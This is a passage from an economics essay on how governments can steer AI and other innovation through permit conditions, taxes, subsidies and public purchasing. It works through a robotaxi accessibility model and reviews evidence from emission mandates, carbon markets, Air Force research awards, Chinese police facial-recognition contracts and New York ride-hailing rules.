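Exit is more profitable than redirection when 100(1 − *s*) is greater than 60, so when *s* is below 0.4. Above that, the company switches to B everywhere. The side version is never the most profitable choice, because no value of *s* lets it beat both exit and redirection. It beats exit only if B earns back its development cost in the permit cities, so 60*s* must exceed 30 and *s* must be above 0.5. It beats redirection only if A's extra earnings elsewhere cover A's own development cost, so 40(1 − *s*) must exceed 30 and *s* must be below 0.25.

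Now suppose each design costs only 10. B pays for itself in the permit cities once 60*s* exceeds 10, or when *s* is above about 0.17. A remains worth developing while 40(1 − *s*) exceeds 10, or while *s* is below 0.75. Between those two points the company makes both. The profits at a few values of *s* are as follows:

| Development cost per design | Share *s* under permit | Exit | Side version | Redirection | Company's choice |
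|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 60 | 36 | 30 | Exit |
| 30 | 0.3 | 40 | 28 | 30 | Exit |
| 30 | 0.6 | 10 | 16 | 30 | Redirection |
| 30 | 0.8 | −10 | 8 | 30 | Redirection |
| 10 | 0.1 | 80 | 76 | 50 | Exit |
| 10 | 0.3 | 60 | 68 | 50 | Side version |
| 10 | 0.6 | 30 | 56 | 50 | Side version |
| 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 48 | 50 | Redirection |

At a share of 0.6, the company complies fully with the permit in both cases. It redesigns its whole business if development is expensive, but if development is cheap, it builds a special car for the permit cities and leaves its main product alone. A city cannot tell which has happened by counting the accessible cars on its own streets.

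Cheap development therefore makes a condition easier to satisfy but less likely to redirect innovation. AI developers can often make a local version of a product by changing a setting, adding a filter or doing some extra training, so conditions on such features will tend to produce side versions. Training a large new model is far more expensive, so a condition on training is closer to the all-or-nothing case, where the company may leave the market as easily as change what it develops.

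Timing also changes the result. If the company has already developed A when the cities act, dropping A saves nothing, so the company keeps selling it wherever it can unless the permit area covers the whole market. If B still costs 30, the company leaves the permit area when *s* is below 0.5 and makes a side version when *s* is above that. Full redirection is possible only when the company must spend money on the next generation of cars, so a city that wants to influence that generation should announce its condition before the spending starts.

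A side version can still matter later. In the cheap-development case at a share of 0.6, the company makes both cars. Suppose its engineers learn enough from building B that the next generation of B could earn 80. Selling both cars would then bring in 68 and selling only B would bring in 70, so the company would drop A. Early leads persist because research builds on itself, but the same process can turn a minor product into the main one. This depends on the engineers learning from the work, and they will learn little if the company just buys vans with ramps.

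The example leaves out rival companies and assumes that each city is worth the same to the company. A service that needs national coverage to attract customers would lose more by leaving than the company in the example would.

### What officials cannot know

All of this assumes that design B is better for the public. Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1945 essay that no central authority can hold the knowledge needed for such judgements. People know their own circumstances, and prices combine what they know without anyone having to collect it. A permit condition replaces this with an official's guess. Worse, it removes the evidence that would correct the guess, because nobody may sell the forbidden design and find out who wanted it.

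Gans applies a version of this argument to AI in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*. Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. But expertise commands a high price partly because it is scarce, and a tool that spreads an ability makes it less scarce. Gans notes that schools also make abilities less scarce, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Gans does not think anyone can sort AI products in advance by their effect on workers. Before economists recommend a remedy, Gans wants them to identify what the market fails to price.

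Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples support Gans here. They consider an AI assistant that coaches custodial workers potentially pro-worker, but not Amazon's app for managing delivery drivers, though they guess that the two are technically similar. The difference is how the employer intends to use the tool. If a permit office inspected only the software, its approval of the first tool could also cover the second.

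The best reply to Hayek is that a government can choose a goal without knowing the best way to reach it. A city can require robotaxis to carry wheelchair users without knowing whether a ramp or a lift is better, because the company can find out. Whether disabled people should have access at all is a political question, and prices are a poor way to settle it because they give more weight to people with more money. The knowledge objection is therefore much weaker against conditions that state a result and leave the method open than against conditions that prescribe a design.

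In his 2023 paper, Acemoglu also attempts what Gans asks for. He estimates the unpriced harms and markups in industrial automation, health care and energy, and concludes that the distortions can be large. But an average distortion across industrial automation is a poor guide to the effects of one new AI product. For employment goals, Gans's argument is stronger, at least for permits, because a permit office must rule on particular products and nobody can reliably predict their effects on jobs.

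### Capture, entry and rivals abroad

Even a well-informed permit office may end up serving the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A robotaxi company cares a great deal about its permit, employs the experts who understand the cars, and meets the officials every month, while each rider cares only a little and never attends. Conditions meant to steer innovation are especially vulnerable to this influence because officials have to decide how many accessible cars are enough, and a company can present what it has already built as a concession.

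Officials can also use vague conditions to punish companies they dislike, as critics have alleged about reviews of AI models in 2026.

Taxes and public contracts also attract lobbyists, so the risk of capture is more a reason to write conditions carefully than to choose any particular tool. Published numbers and fixed review dates limit private bargaining but do not eliminate it.

Permits also favour established companies. If an application costs 5, it takes a twentieth of the earnings of a company that makes 100, but half the earnings of a newcomer that makes 10. Acemoglu and colleagues argue for steering, but they also provide evidence for this objection. One of their nine proposals is to loosen occupational licences, because most research finds that licensing stifles competition and raises prices, with mixed effects on quality at best. The American Medical Association, for example, has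 for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more of the work once reserved for doctors. Acemoglu and colleagues also attribute part of the bias towards automation to the dominance of a few AI companies. A costly permit could protect those companies and so strengthen the bias it was meant to reduce.

A government can limit the damage by applying the condition only to companies above a certain size, such as those with more than 500 cars. Newcomers may gain when a large company leaves. In the expensive-development case, at a share of 0.3, the permit cities offer 18 to anyone who provides design B. That is too little for a company that must spend 30 to develop the design, but enough for one that can develop it for 15. Smaller ride-hailing services moved into Austin, Texas, after Uber and Lyft left in 2016. But if nobody can develop the design cheaply enough, the cities have no service.

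Competition from other countries is harder to deal with. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", in which people are free to try new things by default and the law deals with harms as they appear. In Thierer's view, rules designed to prevent hypothetical worst cases also prevent the best outcomes, and innovators move to places that welcome them. The theory of persistent leads implies that this problem is worse for a national government. While its own companies work on design B, foreign rivals improve design A and gain a lead that outlasts the permit. The country then imports the technology it wanted to avoid, despite its efforts to steer innovation.

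This argument is strong for products that a company can develop in one country and sell everywhere else. It is weaker for services that must operate locally. A foreign robotaxi in Los Angeles needs the same permit as an American one, so home companies lose no domestic sales to foreign ones, although they may still lose exports. A condition that covers a large part of world sales can redirect foreign companies too.

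Thierer disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about whether society can reverse its mistakes. If it can, learning by trial and error does little harm and requiring permission is mostly a hindrance. If it often cannot, a slow start is worth a good deal of lost growth. But Acemoglu and Lensman model a single economy, so they do not show that one country gains by waiting while others go ahead.

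### Permits compared with taxes, subsidies and public research

All of these tools change what a company earns from each design, so we can use the same example to compare them. A tax that took more than 40 percent of A's earnings everywhere would make B the better choice. If the tax applied only in some cities, it would have the same border problem as the permit, and the company could still develop a side version. Taxes have the advantage of letting companies respond in whatever way costs them least, including paying the tax if B would be extremely expensive. This flexibility suits harms like carbon emissions, which officials can measure and which do the same damage per tonne wherever they come from.

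A tax works badly where everyone needs at least a minimum. A company could pay the tax in full and still leave a city without a single car that a wheelchair user can board. Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of prices and quantities gives a rule for officials who do not know companies' costs. A fixed quantity is safer if the damage rises steeply as companies fall short, and a price is safer if the cost of complying rises steeply. For access, the loss is greatest where no accessible cars exist, which favours setting a minimum through a permit.

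Subsidies avoid exit, since a company that refuses the money can carry on as before, but taxpayers bear the cost. In the cheap-development case with a share of 0.3, the company sells A everywhere and makes 90 without any condition, and the permit reduces this to 68. To get the same side version through a subsidy, a city would have to pay the company the difference of 22. The permit costs the treasury nothing directly, but the company may recover some of the 22 through higher fares. Subsidies are therefore the better choice when a goal is expensive and the company could easily leave, and when voters are willing to pay openly.

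Public research can improve the design itself. Suppose a public laboratory invents a cheap automatic wheelchair restraint, and B can now earn 80 across the whole market. The company would still prefer A if free to choose, but the share at which it switches to B everywhere falls from 0.4 to 0.2 when development costs 30, and from 0.75 to 0.5 when development costs 10. Research is the better starting point when nobody knows how to build what the public wants, and it makes a later permit more effective. But it is slow, and frontier AI research has shifted towards private companies. Industry hired close to 70 percent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. They still think the roughly $3 billion a year the federal government spent on AI research between 2022 and 2024 was enough to make a difference.

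A permit is the best of these tools when the goal is a minimum that officials can check, the service has to operate on the spot, and the area covered is large enough to justify the cost of a second version. Wheelchair access to robotaxis fits quite well, especially if several large cities act together. Employment fits badly because officials cannot check a new product's effect on jobs before release, and most of that effect depends on employers who hold no permit. Changing the taxes on labour and equipment would affect all those employers, whichever AI they buy. If AI eventually devalues labour as far as Korinek and Stiglitz think possible, redistribution would do more for workers than either permits or these tax changes.

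## Statistical studies of mandates and public purchasing

The example of the two car designs implies that a condition redirects a company only if it covers enough of the market and comes before the company has spent its development money. Economists can look for such effects in industries where governments have imposed conditions for decades. Carmaking has the longest record, and Chinese facial recognition provides the best direct evidence on AI.

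Governments do not impose conditions at random, which makes the effects hard to measure. A legislature tightens emission rules when voters worry about smog, and carmakers may be working on cleaner engines for the same reason. Police forces tend to buy from firms that were already growing. A rise in inventions after a mandate or a contract therefore proves little unless it can be compared with the record of similar firms that had no mandate or contract, ideally by chance. The studies differ mainly in how close to chance their comparisons are.

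Many of these studies count patents, which record the date, the inventor and the type of technology. But companies patent many things they never sell, so patents are a better guide to what engineers are working on than to whether the public got what the government wanted.

### Mandates on carmakers

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 percent within about five years. Nobody knew how to do this at a price drivers would pay, so the law became the standard example of technology forcing. It limited emissions but let carmakers choose how to reduce them. Most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Carmakers won several delays, however, and the full cuts took until about 1981.

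Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, compared patents on automotive emission controls with a detailed history of the emission standards between 1970 and 1998. Carmakers and their component suppliers both innovated under the standards and introduced more advanced controls. An earlier version, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, also used industry records and interviews with experts involved in the work. It presents the result as support for the Porter hypothesis that well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovate in ways that also benefit them.

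Every company that sold cars in the United States faced the same federal standards, so this design has no comparison group of unaffected carmakers. It relies on timing, and two oil shocks and strong Japanese competition came in the same years. Even so, the causal claim is easier to believe here than for most products, because a catalytic converter raises a car's price and does almost nothing for its driver. It is hard to think of a reason to invent one other than the standards. Converters later spread to Europe, largely because European governments adopted their own strict limits.

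In 1990 California's Air Resources Board told the seven largest carmakers that 2 percent of the cars they sold in the state in 1998 must produce no exhaust. The quota would rise to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, and the carmakers argued that batteries were not ready. In 1996 the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003 in return for promises of demonstration fleets. It later let very clean petrol cars and hybrids count towards much of the remaining quota. General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and some dealers sued anyway, and in 2002 a federal judge blocked the revised rule. In 2003 the board rewrote the rule so that, for several years, companies could comply partly by building a small number of fuel-cell cars. By then General Motors had ended its electric car programme, and it crushed most of the cars.

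California relaxed the rule after carmakers said they would miss the target, but it kept the mandate, with quotas that later rose again and credits that carmakers could trade. Fiat responded with an electric 500 that it sold in the United States only in California and Oregon. Its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, asked the public not to buy one, because the company lost $14,000 on each sale. Tesla, a newcomer that built only electric cars, sold its spare credits to rivals. These sales earned it about $68 million in the first quarter of 2013, far more than its profit for the quarter, its first ever. California's fund for wheelchair-accessible rides also lets companies pay instead of changing their vehicles, but under the car mandate much of the money went to a company developing the technology that the state wanted.

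Nobody can say precisely how much of today's electric car industry the mandate caused. In 2000 Burke, Kurani and Kenney, at the University of California, Davis, reported to the board that patents on electric vehicles had climbed after the mandate. But all the large carmakers sold in California, so there was again no comparison group. Progress also had other sources, since Toyota was developing its hybrid for Japan and laptop makers were paying for better batteries. The mandate's survival is uncertain. In June 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission for California's latest version, which would have phased out sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

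### Fuel prices and carbon prices

Studies of prices usually have better comparisons than studies of mandates, because prices affect firms to different degrees. In a 2016 paper, Aghion and co-authors found that a carmaker's past patents shape its next ones. They used patents from 80 countries over several decades and sorted them into clean patents, such as those for electric and hybrid cars, and dirty patents for combustion engines. They calculated a fuel price for each firm by taking a weighted average of the prices, including tax, in the countries where it was active. They based the weights on patents filed before the study period, so that a firm's later decisions could not affect the price assigned to it.

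If fuel prices rise in Germany but stay flat in the United States, a carmaker with most of its business in Germany faces a larger increase that year than an American rival does. Comparing such firms within the same year removes the effect of industry-wide changes, such as a breakthrough in batteries. In the main estimates, a 10 percent higher fuel price is associated with roughly 10 percent more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. The change is slow because firms tend to keep developing the kind of technology they already know. In the paper's simulation, fuel prices had to rise about 40 percent for clean technology to overtake dirty technology within about 15 years. The estimates may still partly reflect other green policies that countries adopted while raising fuel taxes, though the paper controls for several of them.

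*Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) examines how the European Union's carbon permit system affected patenting. Since 2005 the EU has required industrial plants above a certain size to hold a tradable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A firm with one large plant may therefore be covered while a similar firm with two smaller plants is not. Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched regulated firms with unregulated ones in the same country and industry that had similar sales and patent histories, then compared how their patenting changed after 2005.

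Europe's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting among the firms it regulated by as much as 10 percent and did not reduce their other patenting. It raised low-carbon patenting across Europe by less than 1 percent, because the regulated firms file only a small share of the patents. Few unregulated firms resemble the largest polluters, which makes the effect on those polluters hard to estimate.

The gap between 10 percent and 1 percent suggests that the company holding a permit may not be the one that invents the solution. American exhaust standards also affected component suppliers, because carmakers had to buy parts that worked. A robotaxi operator required to carry wheelchair users might similarly increase demand from firms that make ramps and restraints, but only if paying to avoid the requirement would not be cheaper.

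### Purchasing with a mission

Mission-oriented procurement is public purchasing meant to produce a new solution to a stated public problem. *Public procurement and innovation* (Edler and Georghiou, 2007) helped revive interest in it among European governments, which had mostly supported innovation by paying for research. Edler and Georghiou distinguish general procurement, in which innovation is one criterion for ordinary purchases, from strategic procurement, in which a government buys a technology to create a market for it. The economist Mariana Mazzucato goes further and argues that governments should choose ambitious public goals, as the United States did with the Moon landing, and use their research money and purchasing power to get many industries working on them.

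*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) lists conditions that public support should carry. Companies might have to make the resulting products affordable and widely available, direct their activity towards a social goal, share their profits with the public, or reinvest them in areas such as research and worker training. Only the conditions on direction are meant to change what companies develop. The others mostly determine who benefits, so an AI developer could share its profits with the state and still build the model it had planned.

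The paper gives examples of such conditions and a way to classify them, but does not estimate their effects. The best statistical work on purchasing has studied the related questions of how tightly a government should specify what it wants and whether a contract for one product leads firms to develop others.

### Air Force contracts and German tenders

The US Air Force created an unusually good test of the first issue. It makes small research awards to small businesses, and traditionally asked for highly specific products, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added an open competition, where firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches.

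Their regression discontinuity design compares applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Three evaluators independently scored each application on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. The Air Force ranked the totals and funded applications from the top until the money ran out. Applicants on either side of the line are much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. A single evaluator could hardly push a favourite across the line, because the scores often disagreed. Four-fifths of applicants had at least one score that was at odds with their final result.

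The main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting an ordinary defence contract by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by about 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards, which paid three times as much, had no positive effect on any of these. The only benefit they appeared to bring was a better chance of winning more small-business awards, and the evidence for that is weak.

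Open awards raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points even among 507 firms that had applied to the conventional programme before trying the open one. Howell and colleagues examined this group because the open calls attracted younger firms, which might have explained the calls' success. Within the conventional programme, winners also produced more and better patents when the request was vaguer. The exact size of the main effects is uncertain, but the evidence for their direction is convincing.

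The open calls did not specify a result, so this finding is not evidence for conditions that specify a result and leave the method open. The calls asked for "unknown unknowns" and encouraged firms to adapt technology they were already developing for private customers. They gave the Air Force access to commercial technology more than they changed what firms wanted to build. A rule that robotaxis must carry wheelchair users falls somewhere between the two kinds of call, and the study did not test that kind of rule.

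Germany moved in the opposite direction from the Air Force's reform when a 2009 change to its procurement law allowed agencies to make innovative features a criterion for choosing suppliers. Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar (2020), in *Public Procurement of Innovation*, studied 3,410 firms to see whether this worked. They measured the share of each firm's 2012 turnover that came from new products and services, according to *Public Procurement Can Speed up Innovation*, a summary by ZEW, the research institute that runs the underlying survey.

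Firms that win innovation contracts may already be more innovative than others, which would make the contracts look more effective than they are. Czarnitzki and colleagues therefore used four methods with different weaknesses: ordinary regression, matching winners with similar firms, comparing changes over time, and instrumental variables, which isolate the part of a firm's exposure to the contracts that is unrelated to how innovative it already was. All four showed a significant increase in turnover from new products, but the increase came mainly from incremental improvements and much less from products that were new to the market.

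*Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026) is less encouraging about public purchasing in general. It found that German firms more exposed to public contracts launched fewer products that were new to the market and earned more from existing ones. Firms with one standard deviation more exposure were 0.20 percentage points less likely to launch a product new to the market. This is a correlation, and it may arise because safe, established firms are the ones that seek government work. The paper's explanation is still plausible. Public buyers usually reward suppliers for delivering exactly what the contract describes, so suppliers gain little from inventing anything else.

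### Police contracts and Chinese facial recognition

The best evidence that purchasing can change AI development comes from Chinese police contracts. Developers train facial recognition software on huge numbers of images of faces, ideally the same faces from many angles, which street cameras provide. Police forces own the cameras and hire private firms to analyse the video. In a 2018 contract, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

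In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether firms that did this work went on to produce more software for private customers. The work could lead to more such software, because an algorithm trained on police video could also help a shop track its customers, and a firm that handles police data learns to manage large datasets. It could also lead to less, because engineers busy with a police system cannot write software for shops at the same time.

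Researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. Chinese firms must register new software with a ministry, so the researchers could count each firm's products. They labelled 13,000 of these products by hand and trained a program to sort the rest by intended customer.

The main comparison is between firms that all won police contracts but probably got different amounts of data. Comparing firms with and without police contracts would be unreliable, since the police choose their suppliers. A contract counts as data-rich if the city or region had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median when it signed, and as data-scarce otherwise.

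In the paper's data, firms in the data-scarce group had registered about 8.8 commercial products each before their first police contract. Three years afterwards, they had added about 5.8 more than the general trend would predict. Firms in the data-rich group started with about 10.1 and added about 7.7 more than the trend. The 5.8 could reflect anything that comes with a police contract, including money, prestige and political connections. The extra 1.9 in the data-rich group is the estimated effect of the data, equal to about a fifth of the firms' earlier commercial output, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Government software also rose, by 2.9 extra products, so police work did not crowd out commercial software.

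This method, known as triple differences, removes whatever is constant about a firm and whatever affects all the firms at once. Data-rich firms might still have been about to pull ahead anyway, since they were older, had more capital and had already produced more software. But before the contracts, their output was not growing any faster than other firms'. The effect also survived controls for the value of the contract, the tasks it involved and the wealth of the place that signed it. It held when Beraja and colleagues left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out contracts with a firm's home province. To test whether a data-rich contract helped a firm only by advertising its quality, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent companies already had government contracts through another subsidiary. These subsidiaries had less reputation to gain, but the effect was still there.

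The study uses the number of cameras as a proxy for data transfers, which nobody observed directly. The sorting program identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 percent of the time. The study counts products but has no information on their profits, and the typical new product was an improvement on existing technology rather than a breakthrough. Within those limits the study is careful, and the economist Matilde Bombardini called it creative and important in a conference discussion (Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*).

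The contracts did not require commercial software. The police wanted surveillance, and the commercial products were a by-product of the data. The study is therefore good evidence that a government can influence the AI industry through what it buys, but weaker evidence that it can do so on purpose. An earlier version of the paper, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), included a model of directed technical change in which a surveillance state's demand for AI may happen to raise growth, but may also distort innovation, draw resources away from other uses and infringe on civil liberties.

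### Unrest, weather and police purchasing

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition to control protest, whether the technology works for that purpose, and how the purchases affect the firms that supply it.

One study matched local police purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in police purchases of facial recognition the next quarter. Police also bought more cameras. Forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of their new recruits worked at desks.

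Unrest and police purchases might both result from something else, such as a fast-growing local economy, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When protests are happening elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or poor visibility affect whether people in a particular city protest too. The weather is unrelated to police budgets, so the unrest it helps to cause is close to random. A statistical procedure chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations, which left the researchers less room to pick the ones that gave the answer they wanted. Unrest predicted this way had an even larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

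The method fails if weather affects purchases by some route other than unrest, for example by damaging the local economy and reducing tax revenue. Controlling for local income and government revenue did not change the result. The weather measures also did not predict purchases when the researchers used them without combining them with unrest elsewhere in China.

To test whether the technology suppresses unrest, they also compared how strongly protest-friendly weather led to unrest in places with more or less police AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Facial recognition bought by banks, schools and other bodies outside the police had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run cities.

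The researchers then followed the suppliers. They classed a police contract as politically motivated if the place that signed it had had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over two years, a firm's first such contract led to about ten more software products, a 49 percent increase, and about five of them were commercial. These firms also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that won contracts from other agencies in the same places. That is a large increase, since only about 1 percent of suppliers had exported at all.

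The estimated effect on commercial software depends on what the comparison holds constant. Police suppliers produced 5.5 more commercial products than firms that won contracts from other agencies in places with equal unrest. After adjusting for the size of the firm and of the contract, the gap fell to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues argue that this adjustment goes too far, because the contract's money is one of the ways it helps a firm. When they used the weather to identify places with unrest, the adjusted gap was 1.6 and statistically significant. The effect is probably real but could well be less than half the 5.5 estimate.

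They also found that firms that never won a contract, but had headquarters in the same places as the winners or belonged to the same parent company, did not produce less commercial software. This suggests that the contracts enlarged the industry and did not just move business around within it.

But the study covers only facial recognition firms, so its data would not show whether police demand drew engineers and investment away from, say, medical imaging. For steering, the most important gap in both papers is that they can show facial recognition grew but not what, if anything, it displaced.

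The results are also uncomfortable for supporters of steering, because public purchasing can strengthen whichever uses of AI a government buys, good or bad. In China the government bought AI for political control, which few people would call a public goal, and the contracts both served that goal and helped the suppliers grow. Beraja and colleagues claim only that repression contributed to the growth of Chinese AI, not that it was the main cause.

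### Carrying the results over to frontier AI

None of these studies covers a frontier model, and their findings may not apply to one. The cases differ in how much of the market the government controlled, whether officials could measure what they asked for, and how long the effect took.

| Case | Reach | Measurable target | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American exhaust standards | Every new car sold in the country | Pollutants per mile | About 5 years to the first converters, 11 to the full cuts |
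| California's electric car quota | Roughly a tenth of American car sales | Share of cars sold without exhaust | More than 20 years to large sales |
| European carbon market | Large plants in the participating countries | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Within about 5 years |
| Air Force open calls | Small firms seeking one large buyer | None | Within about 3 years |
| Chinese police contracts | A major buyer with data that private firms lacked | Set by each contract, such as images stored | 1 to 3 years |

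China's police had more influence over facial recognition than most governments have over frontier AI, mainly because they held street video for which private firms had no good substitute. Developers of large language models need governments less, since they train mostly on text from the web, licensed material and their own users' conversations. Health records and satellite images are closer to the Chinese case, and Beraja and colleagues mention both as areas where public data could shape AI. Even in China, the result may not carry over easily to other sectors. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), a survey of the research, describes institutional and technical obstacles that keep government data from reaching firms in those sectors.

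Purchasing gives governments even less influence. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, whose combined revenue was many billions of dollars. In the early 1960s, by contrast, NASA's Apollo guidance computer used more than half of the integrated circuits made in the United States, by a common estimate. Today governments might have that much buying power only in software for schools or hospitals.

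Exhaust standards worked partly because the company and the regulator could test the same car on the same machine and get the same number. Some goals for AI could be measured almost as reliably, such as a minimum accuracy in Welsh or a limit on the electricity used per answer, but the effect on jobs could not. Numerical standards also encourage cheating. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. A developer could similarly train a model to do well on a published language test without making it much better at the language.

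Mandates and public purchasing can change software faster than they change cars. The Chinese firms needed no new factories to turn police data into commercial products, and the difference began to show within a year. But frontier developers now replace their models within months, so a condition that names a particular ability could be out of date before anyone has measured its effect. A requirement on the service, such as how many robotaxis must be able to carry a wheelchair, should last longer because the need does not change with each new model.

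The evidence takes longer to produce. Howell and colleagues had to follow firms for about three years after the last award, and the Chinese studies appeared three to four years after the last contracts they cover. Governments could shorten the wait by planning the comparison before they make any awards. A public body that awards supercomputer time by scored competition could use the Air Force method at almost no cost if it kept the scores of applicants just below the line. It would need to preserve those scores carefully, because several years of the Air Force's own are missing after someone destroyed them by mistake in 2016.

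## Case records: city licences for ride-hailing

Uber, Lyft and their rivals, which match passengers with drivers through an app, were among the first software companies to need a local government's permission to operate. Because only a few companies were involved and each city wrote its own rules, economists rarely have enough similar firms to run the kind of test they ran on Air Force awards. But the cases show how a company complies with a condition or avoids it, which patent counts would not measure.

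### New York

In August 2018 New York's City Council let the Taxi and Limousine Commission limit the number of for-hire vehicles, the licensed cars that Uber and Lyft drivers use. The commission stopped issuing most new licences but made an exception for wheelchair-accessible cars. The cap therefore partly steered the fleet toward accessible cars, because they were the easiest kind to add.

Of the 1,241 new licences issued between February 2025 and January 2026, 1,206 were for accessible vehicles, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026). The fleet had shrunk to 103,618 vehicles, 14 percent below its level in August 2019. The City of New York counted 7,488 accessible for-hire vehicles in the first four months of the 2026 fiscal year, about 7 percent of the fleet and slightly fewer than a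 year earlier. So licences issued under the exception have replaced accessible cars as they retired, without increasing their number.

The cap also cost some drivers money. Those without a vehicle licence have to rent a licensed car, and the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) reports that the cap expanded the rental market. The commission estimates that a petrol car costs its driver $1.03 a mile if rented and $0.75 if owned.

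### The New York pay formula

The commission's minimum pay rule took effect in February 2019. Before it, 96 percent of drivers for the large apps earned less than $17.22 an hour, which the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2018) treated as a self-employed driver's equivalent of a $15 minimum wage. *Regulating TNCs* (2019) gives the formula with its original rates:

*Minimum pay per trip = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) ÷ utilisation rate + a bonus for shared rides*

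The utilisation rate is the share of drivers' logged-in time with a passenger in the car. The commission initially set it at 58 percent for the whole industry. For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the distance is worth $4.73 and the time $8.61, for a total of $13.34. Dividing by 0.58 gives $23.00. The extra $9.66 pays for the driver's time waiting for the trip and driving to the pickup. At a utilisation rate of 50 percent, the same trip would have to pay about $26.70, so a company that keeps its drivers busy pays less per trip.

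Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020), in *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*, studied nearly 500 million trips from before and after the rule. About half of earlier trips had paid less than the new minimum. That share fell to 4 percent in the rule's first month and about 1 percent for the rest of 2019. Average hourly pay before expenses rose from $28.27 in June 2018 to $30.75 in June 2019. Pay per trip rose most, by 15.4 percent, in the middle of weekdays, when it had been lowest.

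Passengers waited 4.79 minutes on average, down from 5.82. Fares rose 5.9 percent, but they rose by a similar amount in Chicago, which had no pay rule. The companies' share of the fare fell from 15 to 12.5 percent.

James Parrott and Michael Reich, who wrote the study with one co-author, had evaluated the proposed rule for the city, so they were checking a policy they had supported. Their forecast was only partly right. They had expected waits to lengthen by 12 to 15 seconds and shared rides to become more common, but waits fell by about a minute, and shared rides became rarer in both New York and Chicago.

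The cap on vehicles began six months before the pay rule, and a state congestion charge began the day after it. In April 2019 Uber and Lyft also stopped taking on new drivers. Koustas and colleagues therefore describe their results as the "bundled effect" of all these changes. The pay rule probably still caused the increase in pay per trip, because trips below the minimum almost disappeared as soon as it applied. Any of the changes could have caused the shorter waits.

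The limits on new drivers may have mattered a good deal. *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that after Seattle set a pay floor for app-based delivery, the share of time that the most committed drivers spent on paid tasks fell by 11 percentage points. Higher pay per task attracts drivers, who then wait longer for work unless something limits their number.

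### Lockouts

Uber and Lyft later resumed taking on drivers. To keep the utilisation rate up, they instead blocked drivers from the app when demand was low, in 2019 and again in 2024. Logged-out drivers do not count as waiting, so the measured rate rises even if nobody gets more work. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income.

The rule encouraged the lockouts. Each January the commission measured the industry's utilisation for the previous year. If it was at least 53 percent, the pay formula used 58 percent; otherwise, it used the actual figure. At the 2019 rates, the sample trip would pay at least $23.00 if utilisation was 53.0 percent and $25.22 if it was 52.9. That drop of a tenth of a point would raise minimum pay by almost 10 percent for a year, and companies could cheaply prevent it by locking out some drivers in quiet hours.

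The commission rewrote the rule in June 2025. Companies must now give drivers 72 hours' notice before keeping them off the app for a day, and must let drivers who have logged in stay available for 16 hours, with a few exceptions. Each violation carries a $500 fine. The formula now uses 53.3 percent for time and 68.5 percent for distance, both based on the last 12 months without lockouts. Together with higher rates per mile and per minute, these changes raised the minimum for the sample trip to $29.07, and a 3.36 percent inflation increase in March 2026 took it to about $30.

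The commission also stopped adjusting the utilisation rate automatically and will change it only through a public process. This removes most of the companies' incentive to lock drivers out, but also most of their incentive to keep drivers busy, which was the cleverest part of the original formula.

### Green Rides

In October 2023 New York adopted the Green Rides Initiative. It requires Uber and Lyft to send a growing share of trips to cars that are zero-emission or wheelchair-accessible. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission lists targets of 5 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025, 25 percent in 2026 and 40 percent in 2027, rising by 20 points a year to 100 percent in 2030.

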